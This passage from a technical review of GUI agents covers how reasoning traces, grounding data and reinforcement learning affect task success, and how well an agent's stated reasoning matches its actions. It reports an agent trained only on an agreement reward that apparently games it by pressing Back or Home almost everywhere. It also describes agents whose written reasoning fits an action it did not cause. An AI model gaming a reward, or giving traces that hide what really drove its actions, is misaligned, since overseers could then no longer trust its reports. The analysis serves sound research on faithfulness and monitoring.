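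GUI-Libra also tests a smaller penalty for actions that don't match the recording. If few of the agent's answers match, the others may include valid alternatives, so the method shrinks their negative advantages. If most match, the rest are more likely to be mistakes, and the method restores the full penalty. This raised GUI-Libra-4B's success rate on AndroidWorld from 39.1% to 42.6%, again a difference of four tasks. The method is sensitive to its settings. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers reversed the rule, slightly reducing the penalty only when nearly all answers matched, which doesn't fit the explanation for why the method should work.

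### Adding grounding examples to reinforcement learning

Practice at grounding improves clicking but can make an agent worse at choosing actions. Yang and colleagues added 20,000 of GTA1's grounding examples to their 40,000 steps from longer tasks. The table gives the results for agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters:

| Test | 4B | 4B with grounding data | 8B | 8B with grounding data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
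| ScreenSpot-V2 | 92.3% | 94.6% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 54.3% | 61.4% | 54.1% | 59.9% |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web | 49.1% | 43.9% | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| AndroidControl, high-level | 59.8% | 61.3% | 65.6% | 61.7% |
| AndroidControl, low-level | 87.7% | 84.9% | 88.7% | 86.4% |

Both agents improved at grounding, especially on ScreenSpot-Pro, but most of their other scores fell. The clearest loss is the smaller agent's 5.2-point drop on Multimodal-Mind2Web, which has more than 3,300 test steps. AndroidControl has only 398 test steps, so its score changes amount to 6 to 16 steps.

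All the added examples were clicks, which may have made the agents too ready to click when they should have typed or scrolled. If the total amount of training stayed the same, the agents also practised less on longer tasks. A different mixture or longer training might therefore reduce the loss.

Savarese and colleagues avoid the problem by giving planning and clicking to separate models. With GPT-5 planning and GTA1 clicking, the agent completed 61.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks using the 7-billion-parameter GTA1 and 63.4% using the 32-billion-parameter version. This requires running a large general model at every step, and most of the reasoning happens in a model that GTA1's developers did not train.

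## Whether traces improve planning

Long traces can make an agent click less accurately, so they are worth using only if they help it choose better actions. The claim that they help can mean three things: that training on traces produces a better agent, even if it never writes them in use; that writing a trace before each action helps the agent while it works; or that the content of the trace is what helps, rather than something else that comes with it.

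Three claims about traces need separate comparisons. To test whether training on traces helps, developers remove them from the data and train again. To test whether writing traces while working helps an agent, they switch the traces on or off in one trained agent. To test whether the content of the traces matters, they would have to corrupt that content and keep everything else the same.

### One agent with and without traces

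Yang and colleagues used their 3-billion-parameter agent to test the effects of training on traces and of writing them at run time. They trained one version on the usual mixture of traced and direct-action examples, then ran it both with and without traces. Another version had no traces in training or at run time. The AndroidWorld percentages imply 115 tasks, so the table also gives the number of tasks completed.

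| Test | Traces in training and use | Traces in training only | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, before RL | 13.0% (15 tasks) | 8.7% (10 tasks) | 5.2% (6 tasks) |
| AndroidWorld, after RL | 25.2% (29 tasks) | 18.3% (21 tasks) | 12.2% (14 tasks) |
| AndroidControl, high-level, after RL | 55.8% | 52.0% | 48.7% |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web, before RL | 32.0% | 37.1% | 35.2% |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web, after RL | 42.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |

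After reinforcement learning, the agent trained with traces completed 15 more AndroidWorld tasks than the agent trained without them. With trace writing turned off, it completed 8 fewer tasks, so about half of the gain remained. The split was similar before reinforcement learning, when the gain was 9 tasks with traces on and 4 with them off.

The full gain of 15 tasks is fairly firm, since two equally good versions would differ by that much only once or twice in a hundred comparisons. The two halves of that gain are much less certain, because a gap of 7 or 8 tasks would appear by chance about one time in four or five. These estimates ignore differences between training runs, which could be large. The versions rank in the same order before and after reinforcement learning, but this is weak confirmation because the later agents started from the earlier ones.

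Writing traces probably helped this agent choose better actions, since more accurate clicking can't explain the gain. Before reinforcement learning, the agent completed 5 more AndroidWorld tasks with traces than without them, even though it clicked less accurately. After reinforcement learning, it completed 8 more tasks with traces, and its clicks were equally accurate with or without them.

The versions without traces still write a short description of the action and its target before the coordinates, so the test compares long reasoning with a brief label rather than a bare click. The reward in reinforcement learning also required a trace, so the agent had practised with traces before it had to work without them, which could exaggerate the benefit of writing them. But this practice also helped the agent when it acted without traces, raising its completed tasks from 10 to 21.

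### Smaller benefits on recorded screens

Traces didn't help on Multimodal-Mind2Web, the static web test. Before reinforcement learning, the agent did clearly worse when it wrote a trace, by 5.1 points, or about 170 of more than 3,300 steps. After reinforcement learning, the version without traces scored 0.7 points higher than the version with them, a difference of about 23 steps, which is well within chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on traces is better even for an agent that will act directly, but on this test, after reinforcement learning, such an agent scored 42.5% when trained on traces and 43.4% when trained without them.

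The scoring may hide some of the benefit, because static tests reject valid alternatives to the recorded action. When the agent had four attempts at each step, at least one matched the recorded action at 50.2% of the web steps with traces and 47.1% without. On AndroidControl's high-level tasks, the figures were 65.8% and 55.8%. The agent with traces seems to produce a wider range of candidate actions. In real use, however, it has to pick one action at each step, with no recorded action to check it against.

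ByteDance's researchers saw the same pattern in UI-TARS. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version to act with or without thoughts, depending on the prompt. On three static tests, thoughts slightly lowered accuracy when the agent had one attempt but raised it when the agent had 16 or 64. On AndroidWorld, thoughts clearly helped both this version and the 72-billion-parameter one with a single attempt.

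The researchers attribute the static losses to thoughts that mention objects not on the screen or contain wrong conclusions. They explain the AndroidWorld result by the lack of matching training data, which meant reasoning could help the agent adapt. The static tests resembled the training data, so the agent could often act from habit. This is plausible, but AndroidWorld also differs from the static tests because it is live and accepts any successful route. A static test on unfamiliar apps, with several accepted actions per step, would help separate the two explanations.

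### Thinking in commercial models

An early test of commercial models also found a difference between live and recorded tasks. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with a separate thinking version. They ran each model on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks in three set-ups based on two agent designs, M3A and T3A. One set-up used a screenshot with numbered labels on its elements, and the other two used the accessibility tree.

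| Set-up | Claude, off | Claude, on | Gemini, off | Gemini, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A, numbered labels | 55.2% | 64.7% | 35.3% | 32.8% |
| M3A, accessibility tree | 44.8% | 50.0% | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| T3A, accessibility tree | 54.3% | 58.6% | 39.7% | 36.2% |

With numbered labels, Claude completed 12 tasks with thinking that it had failed without thinking, and lost only one. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, even though this is the best of six comparisons. Across all three set-ups, Claude gained 36 tasks and lost 14. Gemini did slightly worse with thinking in all three set-ups, but thinking also changed which tasks it completed. With numbered labels, it lost about 14 tasks and gained about 12.

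Thinking improved Claude's results on AndroidWorld's easy and medium tasks but barely changed them on the hard ones, which is surprising if thinking mainly helps with planning. The hard tasks may have been beyond this model, whose thinking budget was 1,024 tokens.

On 500 examples from AndroidControl, thinking raised Claude's accuracy by 1.0 to 4.4 points, depending on the instructions, and changed Gemini's by −0.4 to 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues examined the 67 cases in which Claude matched the recorded action without thinking but missed it with thinking. In nearly half, Claude chose another action that could also have worked. In another 15%, the single screenshot didn't show whether an earlier condition had been met, and Claude tried to go back and check. Unclear instructions accounted for 12%. Flaws in the benchmark therefore explain about three-quarters of the cases.

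This is direct evidence that static tests can penalise reasonable behaviour by an agent that thinks, but the researchers examined only the cases where thinking seemed to hurt. An agent that acts directly also loses points for valid alternatives, so the 67 cases don't show how much the benchmark shifts the overall comparison.

### What kind of trace, and how much

The ablations in *OPENCUA* mostly compare different kinds of traces. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 trajectories, once with short traces in the style of Aguvis and once with the longer, reflective traces they developed. The model completed 11.5% of OSWorld tasks with the short traces and 15.3% with the reflective ones, or about 42 and 56 of the 369 tasks. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

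The researchers suspect that the reflective traces helped the agent correct its mistakes. The experiment doesn't test this, because the reflective traces were also longer and included more planning. Counting how often each agent repaired an error would be a better test.

Mixing the three levels of text made a larger difference. An agent trained only on L2, which has a thought and an action description, completed 13.1% of tasks. An agent trained for the same number of steps on all three levels completed 18.5%, or about 20 more tasks, even though both wrote L2 text during the test. The researchers say this is consistent with Xu and colleagues' conclusions for Aguvis. *GUI-Libra* similarly combines traced and direct examples. Both results indicate that an agent learns more from traces if it also practises acting with little or no reasoning.

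The level used at run time mattered less. With a limit of 15 actions per task, the agent trained on all three levels completed 16.9% of tasks with L1, 18.5% with L2 and 17.6% with L3. The best and worst differ by only about 6 tasks. A later OpenCUA model of similar size varied by one or two percentage points around its average across three runs on OSWorld-Verified, so a single comparison can't establish this ranking.

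Wang and colleagues contrast their result with those for Aguvis and UI-TARS, where they say L1 beat L2. They attribute the difference to the better quality of the thoughts in their own data. Thought quality may well matter, since the Aguvis thoughts were much shorter. But in the UI-TARS study, direct action did better only on static tests with a single attempt. Thoughts did better on that study's live test, as they did on OSWorld, which is also live.

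*OPENCUA* reports one result without traces, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The base recipe, which trained only on screens and actions, reached 4.4% on OSWorld, or about 16 tasks. The full recipe reached 18.5% with a similar number of trajectories. Besides adding traces, it changed how the model received its history and mixed in other kinds of training data. In separate tests, several screenshots worked much better than one, and general text data helped slightly. The traces' share of the 14-point gap is therefore unknown.

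Training the base recipe with the same screenshots, history and data mixture, but without traces, would fill this gap. The researchers also found that adding trajectories helped little when the data contained only screens and actions, whereas the full recipe improved from 9.8% to 18.5% as they added data. If the matched version without traces also levelled off, that would be good evidence that traces help a model learn from a larger dataset.

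### The cost of thinking at every step

Writing a trace takes time and money because a model produces its output one token at a time. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, thinking made Claude's output 3.1 to 14.8 times as long. On ScreenSpot, the average rose from 38 tokens to 239.

The small *GUI-Libra* agent completes 29 AndroidWorld tasks with reasoning and 21 without. If its answers there are as long as on ScreenSpot-V2 (207 tokens with reasoning and 59 without) and it takes the same number of steps in both modes, it writes roughly 2.5 times as many tokens per completed task when it reasons. Total computation rises by less than this because the agent also has to process screenshots and history at every step. Reasoning may also save some of the time it adds if it prevents wasted clicks.

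GUI agents take many unnecessary steps. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on OSWorld in which agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as routes based on human demonstrations. Most of the running time went on planning and reflection. An agent that thinks for a few seconds before every click can therefore be too slow to use, even if it eventually succeeds.

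Some developers let the agent decide when to think. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes three ways to do this:

- The agent has a "think" tool that does nothing to the environment. It can call the tool when it wants to write out its reasoning.
- The agent drafts several actions without thinking. If the drafts agree, it acts. If they differ, it stops to reason.
- Training teaches the agent to choose at each step between writing a thought and leaving the thought empty.

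Agreement between drafts is an imperfect sign that a step is easy. In the slide example, half of the drafts might open the Insert menu and half might click the table icon, so the agent would stop to think even though both actions work. On a confusing screen, all the drafts might click the same wrong button.

*Think Fast and Slow* (2026) offers the clearest numbers for choosing the depth of thought at each step, though in ALFWorld, the text-only game of household chores. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose among four depths of reasoning. They also trained versions that always used one depth, and one that reasoned freely:

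| Reasoning | Success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always the shallowest | 76.5% | 357 |
| Free-form | 81.5% | 4,069 |
| Always the deepest | 86.5% | 4,641 |
| Chosen at each step | 92.5% | 1,739 |

Deep reasoning beat shallow reasoning by 10 points, but the agent that chose its own reasoning depth did better still with less than half the tokens. Long thoughts may therefore hurt performance on simple steps as well as waste tokens. A GUI agent might gain even more from skipping them, since it also has to click accurately. But it has to judge from a screenshot whether a step is simple, which is harder than judging from a line of text.

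Evidence from GUI agents is more limited. Bai and colleagues report that AdaGUI-R1, a phone agent that adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of the step, wrote 40% fewer unnecessary reasoning tokens. Its training schedule for harder examples increased computation by 23.5%. Another system, with fast and slow modes for finding targets, took 2.6 seconds in fast mode and 5.4 seconds in slow mode. MobileUse, a phone agent that reflects only when needed, reduced reflection overhead to 10%. Savings like these help only if the agent still completes as many tasks, so a fair comparison must include both resource use and success rate.

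### Other explanations for the gain

If an agent completes more tasks after training on traces, its reasoning may have improved, but there are at least three other explanations.

Traces may help partly because they pass on the teacher model's extensive knowledge of software. The teacher is usually a strong model such as Claude or GPT-4.1. In the slide example, the trace includes the fact that tables are under Insert. The smaller model can learn this fact and use it later without writing a trace.

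Traces may also help by giving the agent more computation. A language model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so writing 200 tokens before a click gives it 200 more rounds of processing. In principle, it could use them to work out where to click even if the words were irrelevant.

Finally, traces add 210 tokens of thought per step to the training data, which gives the model much more practice at writing about screens and tasks. This could preserve general skills that training on clicks alone would weaken. The small benefit of general text data in *OPENCUA* is consistent with this, since that text was unrelated to the recorded tasks.

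Some of these explanations make different predictions. One control is to swap the traces between steps, so that each action follows a fluent trace about a different screen. Another is to replace the traces with meaningless filler of the same length. For each explanation, the table gives the likely result of each test if that explanation alone were true.

| Source of the gain | Traces in training only | Swapped traces | Filler |
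|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the trace | Gain mostly disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Knowledge from the teacher | Gain remains | Part of the gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Extra computation | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| More text in training | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |

The *GUI-Libra* results fit a mixture of explanations. Roughly half of the AndroidWorld gain remained without traces at run time, which could be because the model absorbed knowledge from GPT-4.1 or benefited from training on more text. The rest of the gain disappeared, so the agent may also have used the content of its traces or the extra computation. The *OPENCUA* agent did slightly worse with L3 text than with L2, although L3 is longer. This is only weak evidence against extra computation being the whole explanation, because the difference is three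 or four tasks.

Copying a stronger model's actions can also have a large effect, as it probably did for the Windows agent that He, Jin and Liu trained.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report training an agent on swapped traces or filler. The experiment would be simple to set up with the *GUI-Libra* data, because the screens and actions could stay the same in every version. But it would need more testing than usual, because telling a 25.2% success rate from an 18.3% one takes about 560 attempts per version by ordinary statistical standards, or five runs through AndroidWorld. Swapping traces within the same app would make the test more informative, since the traces would still contain the right vocabulary and general facts about the software, and only their link to the current step would be wrong.

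### Training on damaged traces

Researchers have run such controls in other fields, with conflicting results. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes, using logs of A*, a standard search algorithm, as the reasoning traces. Some models were trained with each maze's own trace, and others with traces swapped at random between mazes. On one type of maze, a model trained on swapped traces found a correct path 95.4% of the time, although none of the traces it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving. A model trained on matching traces found a correct path 62.1% of the time.

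At least in this setting, an irrelevant trace can help more than a relevant one. The model trained on swapped traces may have learned to ignore their content and solve the maze from its description in the input, while the other model may have relied on its own trace and repeated any mistakes in it. The result is consistent with the benefit coming from extra computation, and is hard to explain by the content of the trace.

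*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested milder damage on school mathematics, shuffling 10% of the tokens in some sentences of the training traces. Models trained on these traces were almost as accurate as models trained on clean ones, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem, but none of the traces they wrote passed an automatic check. Most of the training text was still intact, so the models could have learned useful content from it. The researchers also point out that a model can write an invalid trace and still do useful reasoning internally.

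In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), by contrast, damaged traces did serious harm. The researchers began with 4,618 correct reasoning traces and changed a third, two-thirds or all of the steps in them:

- When they deleted steps, accuracy fell steadily and eventually returned to the level of the original model.
- When they inserted steps from other correct traces, accuracy also fell, although the traces generally kept their original length.
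- When they put the steps in random order, accuracy fell sharply. The model wrote even longer answers than one trained on the correct order, with more of the usual reasoning words.

The shuffled model had plenty of text in training and plenty of computation at run time, but these were not enough to keep its accuracy up. Errors within individual steps reduced accuracy much less than changing the order of the steps, so the model may have learned mainly how to organise a solution.

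Two differences between the experiments help reconcile these findings. A swapped maze trace is entirely irrelevant, so a model can learn to ignore it. When a trace mixes relevant and misplaced steps, the model has reason to rely on it, and the misplaced steps then lead it astray. The maze traces also came from a fixed algorithm, while the longer reasoning traces used ordinary language, which a pretrained model had already learned.

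GUI traces resemble the second kind more closely. But many GUI steps have an obvious next action, and on those steps a model could learn to ignore a bad trace as easily as the maze models did. A swapped-trace test might therefore give different results for easy and hard steps, so the two sets of results should be reported separately.

A related result comes from *GTR* (2025), which trains a vision-language agent by reinforcement learning while giving it reference thoughts to imitate. In one test, the reference thoughts lacked sound reasoning, and imitating them did not improve the agent. It kept some ability to interpret images, but its reasoning stayed illogical and unconnected to its actions. The test doesn't show whether the agent needed better reasoning or just more correct information about the task.

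The nearest test to a GUI agent comes from *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), in which a small model learned to use websites from a stronger model's recordings. The teacher's blocks of reasoning averaged 1,011 characters. The researchers also trained the student with each block cut off at 500 or 250 characters, and with no reasoning at all. They measured success on WebArena, a live test on self-hosted websites:

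| Reasoning in the training data | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut off at 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Cut off at 250 characters | 26.8% |

Complete traces raised success by 7.9 points, which supports the *GUI-Libra* finding that agents do better overall when they are trained on traces and also write them during use. Shortened traces were worse than no traces. This suggests that the gain did not come just from additional text or computation, since shortened traces should then have produced part of it.

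However, cutting off a trace also teaches the student to stop mid-thought, and it probably removes the end, where a writer usually settles on the action. A fairer test would use complete traces of 500 characters, or full-length traces about the wrong page.

The same researchers also trained a student on recordings from a teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, with a larger thinking budget. The teacher's visible reasoning did not get longer, and the student reached only 24.4%. They argue that the training signal was weaker because the student could learn only from the visible text. The larger budget may also have changed the teacher's actions, so the drop can't be attributed to the text alone. The result is still a warning for developers who train on recordings from commercial models, which often reason at length but show only part of their reasoning.

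## When the stated reasoning and the action disagree

An agent can write a sensible trace and then take an action that doesn't follow from it. In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues noticed that commercial models working on phone tasks sometimes gave answers that didn't match their reasoning. Most benchmarks miss this because they score only the action.

A trace is consistent when the reasoning written in it matches the agent's action. Both are visible, so an observer can check whether they match without knowing how the model produced either.

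### Right and wrong thoughts, right and wrong actions

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, score the trace and the action separately. Let a* be the recorded action, a the agent's action, c the trace, and f(c) the action that the trace implies. Each step gets two scores:

- Exact match is 1 if a = a*, and 0 otherwise.
- Ground-truth alignment is 1 if f(c) = a*, and 0 otherwise.

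An execution gap is a step with a right thought and a wrong action, and a reasoning gap is the reverse. "Right" here means only that the thought or action matches the recording in both the type of action and its details.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, with these results:

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Right thought | 60 | 15 (execution gap) |
| Wrong thought | 5 (reasoning gap) | 20 |

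Exact match is 60 + 5 = 65%, and alignment is 60 + 15 = 75%. The 10-point difference is the execution gap minus the reasoning gap (15 − 5), so alignment exceeds exact match whenever execution gaps are more common than reasoning gaps.

The table only shows that consistency is between 60% and 80%. Thought and action agree at the 60 steps where both are right and disagree at the 20 steps in the two gaps. At the other 20 steps, the agent may have carried out its wrong plan or made a different mistake.

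*PACT* (Cai, Gu et al., 2026) gives a clear example of an execution gap. On a Pinterest screen with a visible + button, the agent writes in its trace that it will tap the button, but it issues a command to launch an app. In another example, the agent's trace specifies a downward swipe, but the agent swipes up. The second error is easy to make because scrolling down a page usually requires an upward swipe.

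In Dong and colleagues' example of a reasoning gap, a user wants to listen to news podcasts in the New York Times app, and the agent is in the health section. In its trace, the agent proposes returning to the home page by clicking the back button in the top left corner. It instead presses the phone's own Back button, which is the recorded action. The scoring marks the thought wrong, probably because it treats the trace as a plan to tap the on-screen arrow. But both buttons may lead to the same page, so the thought could be correct.

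### How often the gaps occur

Dong and colleagues tested six models from three families of phone agents: AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl. They used Android in the Zoo, the high-level tasks in AndroidControl, and CAGUI, a benchmark of Chinese Android apps. Each cell gives the execution gap first and the reasoning gap second, as percentages of all steps:

| Model | Android in the Zoo | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
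|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

The two gaps together cover between 10% and 25% of steps. Alignment exceeded exact match in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Dong and colleagues conclude that these agents often identify the right action but fail to execute it precisely. They attribute the large execution gaps on CAGUI, whose apps were unfamiliar to most of the models, to difficulty finding the target on the screen. Many execution gaps may therefore be grounding failures, where the agent attempted the action it described but missed the target.

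The four exceptions are AgentCPM-GUI on Android in the Zoo and CAGUI, and two UI-TARS versions on Android in the Zoo. Dong and colleagues think these models learned "action shortcuts" during supervised fine-tuning, going straight from a familiar screen to the usual action regardless of their own reasoning, which the training objective allows. AgentCPM-GUI's training on Chinese apps could explain why it had both the highest accuracy and the largest reasoning gap on CAGUI.

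The effect of model size is less clear. Dong and colleagues report that both gaps shrink steadily as UI-TARS grows from 2 to 72 billion parameters, but that execution gaps on AndroidControl remain above 10% even at 72 billion. However, their detailed results list two 7-billion-parameter versions at 9.2% on the same benchmark, which is inconsistent with that steady decline. The larger version of GUI-Owl had smaller execution gaps than the smaller version on two datasets and a larger gap on the third.

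### How reliable the measurements are

Dong and colleagues implemented f(c) with AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the agents in the study, which read each trace and chose the action it implied. To check this evaluator, they sampled 1,800 steps, 200 for each pairing of three agents with three datasets, and had two experts label each step. The evaluator agreed with the experts' labels 77% to 94% of the time, depending on the agent and dataset.

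These figures probably overstate its accuracy. The researchers dropped 369 steps, about a fifth of the sample, because the experts disagreed or at least one couldn't decide. These were probably the hardest steps to judge. The experts also saw the correct action while labelling, which could have made a vague thought seem to point to it.

Evaluator errors can look like a reasoning gap. Suppose an agent's thoughts and actions always agree, and both are right at 76 of 100 steps. If the evaluator marks 12% of those right thoughts as wrong, it will report a reasoning gap of about 9%. This is close to AgentCPM-GUI's result on Android in the Zoo, where exact match was 76.3% and the reasoning gap was 9.4%. The evaluator was wrong on 23% of the labelled steps for that agent and dataset, so its errors alone could account for the whole gap, and the evidence for action shortcuts is therefore weak.

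The evaluator also receives the current screenshot, which it needs to interpret phrases such as "the confirm button below". But on a screen with one obvious next step, it might find the right action without using the thought. If the agent then acted wrongly, the step would count as an execution gap even if the thought was useless. A simple control would be to give the evaluator an empty thought, or one from another step, and count how often it still picks the recorded action.

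When AgentCPM-GUI judges its own traces, it may repeat the choice it made as an agent, which would make its thoughts and actions appear to agree. It did have the smallest execution gaps on two of the three datasets, though better training on those tasks could also explain this.

An independent study, *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger method. Three larger models read each trace, and each model chose an action 32 times. The study took each model's most common choice, then the majority choice across the models, and compared it with the agent's action. On 648 steps, half labeled consistent by people and half inconsistent, this method agreed with the human labels 89.8% of the time.

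They applied it to 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B:

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 5,531 | 456 |
| Wrong action | 1,976 | 2,037 |

In about a quarter of the steps, the agent's action was inconsistent with its trace. The agent acted correctly in 73.7% of the consistent steps and 18.3% of the inconsistent ones. A confusing screen could lead to both inconsistency and errors, so this difference doesn't show that one causes the other. Perfect consistency would also leave many errors in place, because nearly half of the wrong actions matched the trace. In the 456 inconsistent steps where the agent acted correctly, following the trace would usually have led to a wrong action.

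Qu and colleagues also sorted 108 inconsistent steps by type. In 61%, the agent performed a different kind of action from the one in the trace, such as a swipe instead of a tap. In 37%, it performed the right kind of action on the wrong target. Targeting errors therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it.

Extracting a conclusion from free-text reasoning can also produce false mismatches. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied language models playing poker. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch with the action in 26.4% of decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the program read the conclusion from a labelled line instead, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The reasoning often mentioned several possible moves, and the phrase search picked the wrong one.

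GUI agents are often smaller than these models and also have to output coordinates, so their true rate of disagreement is probably higher than 1% or 2%. But the poker result is a good reason to distrust any measure based on keywords in a trace.

### Rewarding agreement

Developers can remove mismatches from the training data, as Yang and colleagues did for *GUI-Libra*, or penalise them during reinforcement learning. Even after filtering, the trained agent can still take actions that don't match its stated reasoning.

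Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, added agreement to the reward for an 8-billion-parameter agent:

r = 0.85 · R(action) + 0.15 · R(agreement)

The first part of the reward compares the action with the recorded one. For the second, a program searches the thought for an intention, such as typing, tapping, swiping or going back, and for details such as the text to type, then checks them against the action. The score is up to 1 if they agree, as low as 0 if they contradict each other, and about 0.5 if the thought is too vague to check, so an agent can't get the full reward by writing vague thoughts.

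With standard reinforcement learning, the stated reasoning contradicted the action in 26.7% of steps without the agreement reward and 16.3% with it. The researchers used the same rule to measure contradictions and to compute the reward, so some of the improvement may come from clearer keywords rather than better agreement.

Task performance changed little. Hu and colleagues tested the agent on 954 ordinary steps and 677 "trap" steps. In the traps, they hid or altered part of the screen or changed the instruction, and the agent was supposed to press Back or Home instead of continuing. The agreement reward raised success on the traps from 76.8% to 78.3% (about 10 more steps) and lowered success on ordinary steps from 66.1% to 64.4% (about 17 fewer steps).

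Another version, trained on the agreement reward alone, succeeded on 77.4% of the traps but only 5.7% of the ordinary steps. Every trap requires a system button, so this agent had probably learned to announce and press Back or Home almost everywhere. Its actions would then match its stated reasoning even when they were wrong for the task.

The rule can miss taps that don't match the agent's reasoning. In one of the paper's cases, an agent has to enter 1500 in a unit converter. It correctly reasons that it needs to add "00", then taps the wrong part of the keypad. Its thought and its action both involve a tap, so a rule that mainly compares action types, typed text and swipe directions would probably pass the step.

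### Keeping the plan and repairing the action

An agreement reward doesn't specify whether the thought or the action should change. If the agent plans to open Insert but clicks Format, it can earn the reward by clicking Insert or by writing a reason to open Format. Cai and colleagues therefore use the recorded action to decide which part to correct.

GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer, so it can also penalize a correct plan. Suppose the agent writes "I will click Insert at (212, 48)", clicks Format, and gets an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes both the wrong click and the correct sentence less likely.

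Cai and colleagues' method, PACT, looks for steps where the plan matches the recorded action but the agent's action matches neither. It makes two changes at these steps. First, it protects the plan by replacing the advantage A on the plan's tokens with max(A, 0). In the example, the sentence gets 0 and the click keeps −0.58. Second, it repairs the action by adding this loss:

L = Σ w · ( log p(a⁻ | x, c) − log p(a⁺ | x, c) )

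Here x is the context, c is the agent's own trace, a⁻ is its wrong action and a⁺ is the recorded action. The positive weight w is fixed for each update and is larger when the model still favours the wrong action. Minimising the loss makes the recorded action more likely after the same trace, so the agent learns to carry out the plan it wrote. If the plan is wrong, PACT leaves the step to ordinary training, because training the agent to take the right action after a wrong plan would do harm.

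The researchers trained four versions of a 9-billion-parameter phone agent, and four desktop versions for OSWorld. The last column gives agreement between thought and action on AndroidControl's high-level tasks:

| Training | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 70 of 116 | 151 of 369 | 83.7% |
| Repairing wrong actions after any plan | 71 of 116 | 152 of 369 | 80.0% |
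| Repairing them only after a right plan | 73 of 116 | 157 of 369 | 86.4% |
| The same, with plan protection (PACT) | 80 of 116 | 163 of 369 | 89.7% |

Correcting actions regardless of the plan that preceded them reduced agreement between plan and action, probably because it taught the agent to produce the right action even when the plan called for a different one. This kind of training could create the shortcuts that Dong and colleagues suspect.

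PACT completed the most tasks on both benchmarks and added only about 2% to the phone agent's training time. But two equally good agents would differ by chance by 10 or more tasks on AndroidWorld about one time in six, and by 12 or more on OSWorld more than one time in three. The versions rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which makes a real benefit more likely, though its size is uncertain.

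The gain in agreement is also smaller than it looks. The percentages cover only steps where a program could identify an intention in the trace, and PACT had fewer of these than the ordinary version. As a share of all 8,444 steps, agreement rose from 81.5% to 83.4%. The program relies on keywords, so a mention of an app's "Home" tab can count as a plan to press the phone's Home button. It also counts a tap as consistent even when it lands about 370 pixels from the planned point on a 1080 by 2400 pixel screen.

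A smaller test gives more direct evidence that PACT repairs the mismatch. Cai and colleagues took 23 steps where the ordinary agent had written a valid plan but then launched an app. They gave that plan to both the ordinary agent and PACT and had each produce only the action. PACT chose the recorded action all 23 times. The ordinary agent chose it 13 times this time, so in some of the original mismatches it may have only narrowly favored launching an app.

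Another test shows why agreement between plan and action is a poor goal on its own. PACT and the version without plan protection each wrote new plans and actions for 30 steps with execution gaps. Both versions' actions matched their plans at 24 of these steps. Of those 24 plans, PACT's were correct at 18 steps and the unprotected version's at only 13. At the other 11, the unprotected version's action followed an incorrect plan.

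PACT can learn only from plans that a program can check. For a tap, the trace has to contain explicit coordinates, which many traces lack. The plan also has to match the one recorded action, so PACT doesn't protect plans for valid alternatives.

### Consistent but unfaithful

To be faithful, a trace must be consistent with the action and also state the considerations that produced it. Hu and colleagues use "faithfulness" more broadly, to cover both agreement and reliance on what is on the screen, but one of their cases shows how consistency and faithfulness differ. An agent has to open Microsoft Outlook, installing it first if necessary. The agent is on the app's download page, but the researchers have removed the Install button from the screenshot.

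The agent writes that the app is not yet installed, so it needs to click the Install button. The screen has no Install button, but the agent clicks where one would normally be. The thought and the action agree, so the step would earn a reward for agreement. But the agent most likely clicked there because it had learned where such pages put the button, and its trace doesn't mention this.

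## Whether the stated reasoning causes the action

The agent that clicked on an Install button that wasn't there gave a reason that fitted its click but probably didn't cause it. A faithful trace contains reasoning that influences the action and includes the other main influences.

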